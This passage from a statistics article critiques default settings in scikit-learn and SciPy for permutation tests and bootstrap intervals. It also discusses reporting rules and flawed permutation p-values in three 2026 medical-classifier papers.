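Few analysts change every setting of a function, so its defaults influence what they publish. By default, scikit-learn's `permutation_test_score` runs 100 shuffles with five-fold cross-validation. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The manual's example reports a p-value of 0.010, which is this minimum, rounded, so more shuffles might have given a much lower value.

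The limit on the p-value becomes a serious problem when an analyst runs several tests. With six tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0083 for any result to be significant at the 0.05 level. The smallest p-value possible with 100 shuffles is about 0.0099, so even a perfect classifier cannot reach that threshold. Where training is fast, running 9,999 shuffles solves the problem.

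More helpfully, the function defaults to a fixed random seed, so rerunning it produces the same shuffles. An analyst has to change the seed deliberately to get another p-value.

SciPy's *bootstrap* function defaults to a 95% confidence interval computed by the BCa method from 9,999 resamples, which is a sensible number. BCa is undefined for a perfect score, so SciPy issues a warning and may return "not a number" for the limits. This is less misleading than the percentile method's interval from 100% to 100%, which readers could mistake for a precise result.

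A less visible mistake can occur with metrics such as F1, which need both the labels and the predictions. An analyst who passes these to the function as two samples has to set its `paired` option to true. By default, the function resamples the two lists separately, which breaks the link between each case's label and its prediction. In the running example, the resampled accuracies would then centre on 50% instead of 65%, and the percentile interval would run from 35% to 65%. For plain accuracy, the analyst can avoid this problem by resampling a single list of right and wrong answers.

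Neither function can tell whether the cases are independent or whether the analyst has already used the labels to select features.

### Reporting rules

Conference rules have had limited success. Christodoulou and colleagues note that MICCAI's reproducibility checklist includes an item on reporting a measure of variation, such as error bars, alongside average results. More than half of the conference's 2023 papers reported none. Any measure of variation satisfies the checklist, even a standard deviation across folds that is of little use for judging the classifier's accuracy.

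The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on devices that use AI in January 2025. It recommends that "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." The draft describes its recommendations as nonbinding, although André and colleagues, whose simulations showed how much coverage depends on the method and the metric, write that the FDA requires intervals.

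Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's centre for medical devices, has said that the agency plans to issue final guidance, according to MedTech Dive. The document is also on an FDA list of planned final guidance.

The request suits the product because a manufacturer usually sells one trained classifier, as the maker of the blood-cell instrument does, and an interval from an independent test set applies to that specific classifier. The draft also calls for details of the study's design, including repeated measurements. Outsiders need these details to judge whether the interval accounts for several images of the same patient.

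It also recommends reporting performance for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age or from a certain hospital. Intervals matter most here. If a subgroup has 25 patients and the classifier is right on 20 of them, the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%, so a company that reported only "80%" would imply that it knows the accuracy much more precisely than it does.

### Label permutation in two papers from 2026

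Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, tried to recognise brain diseases from tissue beside the lesion. They compared four large image models on 245 microscope slides from 186 patients. To avoid retraining, they kept the predictions fixed and shuffled the labels 10,000 times. Every p-value was below 0.0001.

They also checked whether slide size was a confounder, because the way they had collected the tissue made slides from different disease categories differ in size. A classifier given only slide size reached a balanced accuracy of 78.2% on the broadest task, compared with 79.8% for the best image model. The tiny p-value for that task was therefore poor evidence that the models had detected anything in the tissue. Size was of little or no use for the three finer tasks.

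For the finer tasks, the p-values are too small because of how the researchers shuffled the labels. They randomly divided the patients into training and test sets up to 20 times, so the same patient could appear in several test sets. They then shuffled the labels within each test set separately and averaged the results. An unusual patient affects the scores computed with the true labels in several splits at once, but shuffling each test set separately removes this link, so the shuffled averages vary too little.

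This probably makes no difference for the task of telling two broad kinds of tumour apart, where accuracy is about 81% and guessing gives 50%. It matters for the hardest task, identifying the organ where a tumour started. Guessing among four organs gives 25%, and the models averaged between 37.1% and 41.6% over 11 splits, with standard deviations of 11.7 to 16.6 points. With Nadeau and Bengio's correction, these averages are between 1.2 and 2.4 standard errors above 25%. That is weak to moderate evidence, far weaker than p < 0.0001 implies. Schnorrenberg and colleagues did use this correction when they compared the models with each other.

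In *Classification of sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, Takeoka, Yada and colleagues (2026) retrained their classifier for every shuffle of the labels, but repeated too little of the procedure. They recorded the brain waves of 39 people: 23 with Alzheimer's disease, 10 healthy older adults and 6 with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease. They tried thousands of ways to select features from up to 1,030 candidates. The best classifier used 12 features and classified 38 of the 39 people correctly (97.4%) in leave-one-out cross-validation.

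They then ran `permutation_test_score` with 10,000 shuffles. The shuffled scores averaged 45.0%, and the p-value was below 0.0001. But they had used the true labels to choose the 12 features and kept the same features for every shuffle, so the p-value is not valid.

Takeoka and colleagues' own results support this criticism. When they repeated the feature selection without the test person each time, the classifier was right on 33 of 39 people, or 84.6%. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would score 59%, so the brain waves may well still contain useful information. The original classifier misclassified both of the patients with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from an outside data set. Two patients are very few, but a classifier that recognised five in six such patients would miss both only about 3% of the time. Takeoka and colleagues conclude that the classifier's external validity is insufficient.

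A valid permutation test would have required a lot of computation. The stricter procedure selects features 39 × 38 = 1,482 times for each feature count it tries, so 1,000 shuffles would require about 1.5 million rounds of feature selection per count. Using fewer folds and trying fewer feature counts would have made a valid test feasible.

### Comparing an accuracy with its shuffled scores by a t-test

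The brain-computer interface study *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* contains a different error. Fourteen people rested, imagined singing, or imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue, and a classifier had to distinguish six such tasks. For each person, the researchers correctly began by shuffling the labels repeatedly and rerunning the whole analysis. Their error was to then compare the person's true accuracy with the shuffled accuracies in a paired t-test. They reported p < 0.001 for everyone.

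The natural way to run such a test is to subtract each shuffled accuracy from the true one and test whether the average difference is zero. If *a* is the true accuracy, s̄ the mean of the *m* shuffled accuracies and *s* their standard deviation, then

t = (a − s̄)/(s/√m).

The denominator is the standard error of the mean of the shuffled scores. It measures how precisely the shuffles estimate the mean of the null distribution, so it shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds shuffles. But the accuracy with unshuffled labels is a single result, and adding shuffles doesn't reduce its random variation. A permutation test instead counts how many shuffles score at least as high as that accuracy.

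Suppose the classifier in the running example had been right on 22 of the 40 balanced test cases, again answering A 20 times. If the predictions stay fixed and the labels are shuffled, the number of correct predictions averages 20, with a standard deviation of 3.2. It reaches 22 or more in 38% of shuffles, so a classifier that had learned nothing would often score this well. The table shows the t-test result when the numbers of correct predictions across shuffles have exactly this mean and standard deviation.

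| Shuffles | t | p-value from t-test | Permutation p-value with unlimited shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 0.00000001 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 19.7 | Below 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.38 |

With 100 shuffles, almost any score above 20 is "significant", so a classifier that has learned nothing would appear to beat guessing about 38% of the time.

The singing study's conclusion is probably right for most participants, since their accuracies averaged about 60% and the binomial threshold for six tasks was 19.8%. But the reported p-values mean very little. For a person with 60% accuracy, the t-test would give p < 0.001 after as few as three shuffles with typical scores. A permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three shuffles, and it needs at least 1,000 to give one below 0.001.

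The researchers could have obtained valid p-values from the shuffled scores they already had, using the usual formula (b + 1)/(m + 1). Looking at the individual scores might also have led them to notice that shuffled labels gave an average accuracy of 19.6% for one set of tasks. With six equally common tasks, the average should be 16.7%, as it was for the other set. The higher average suggests a fault somewhere in the analysis or the shuffling that a t-test against the mean would not reveal.
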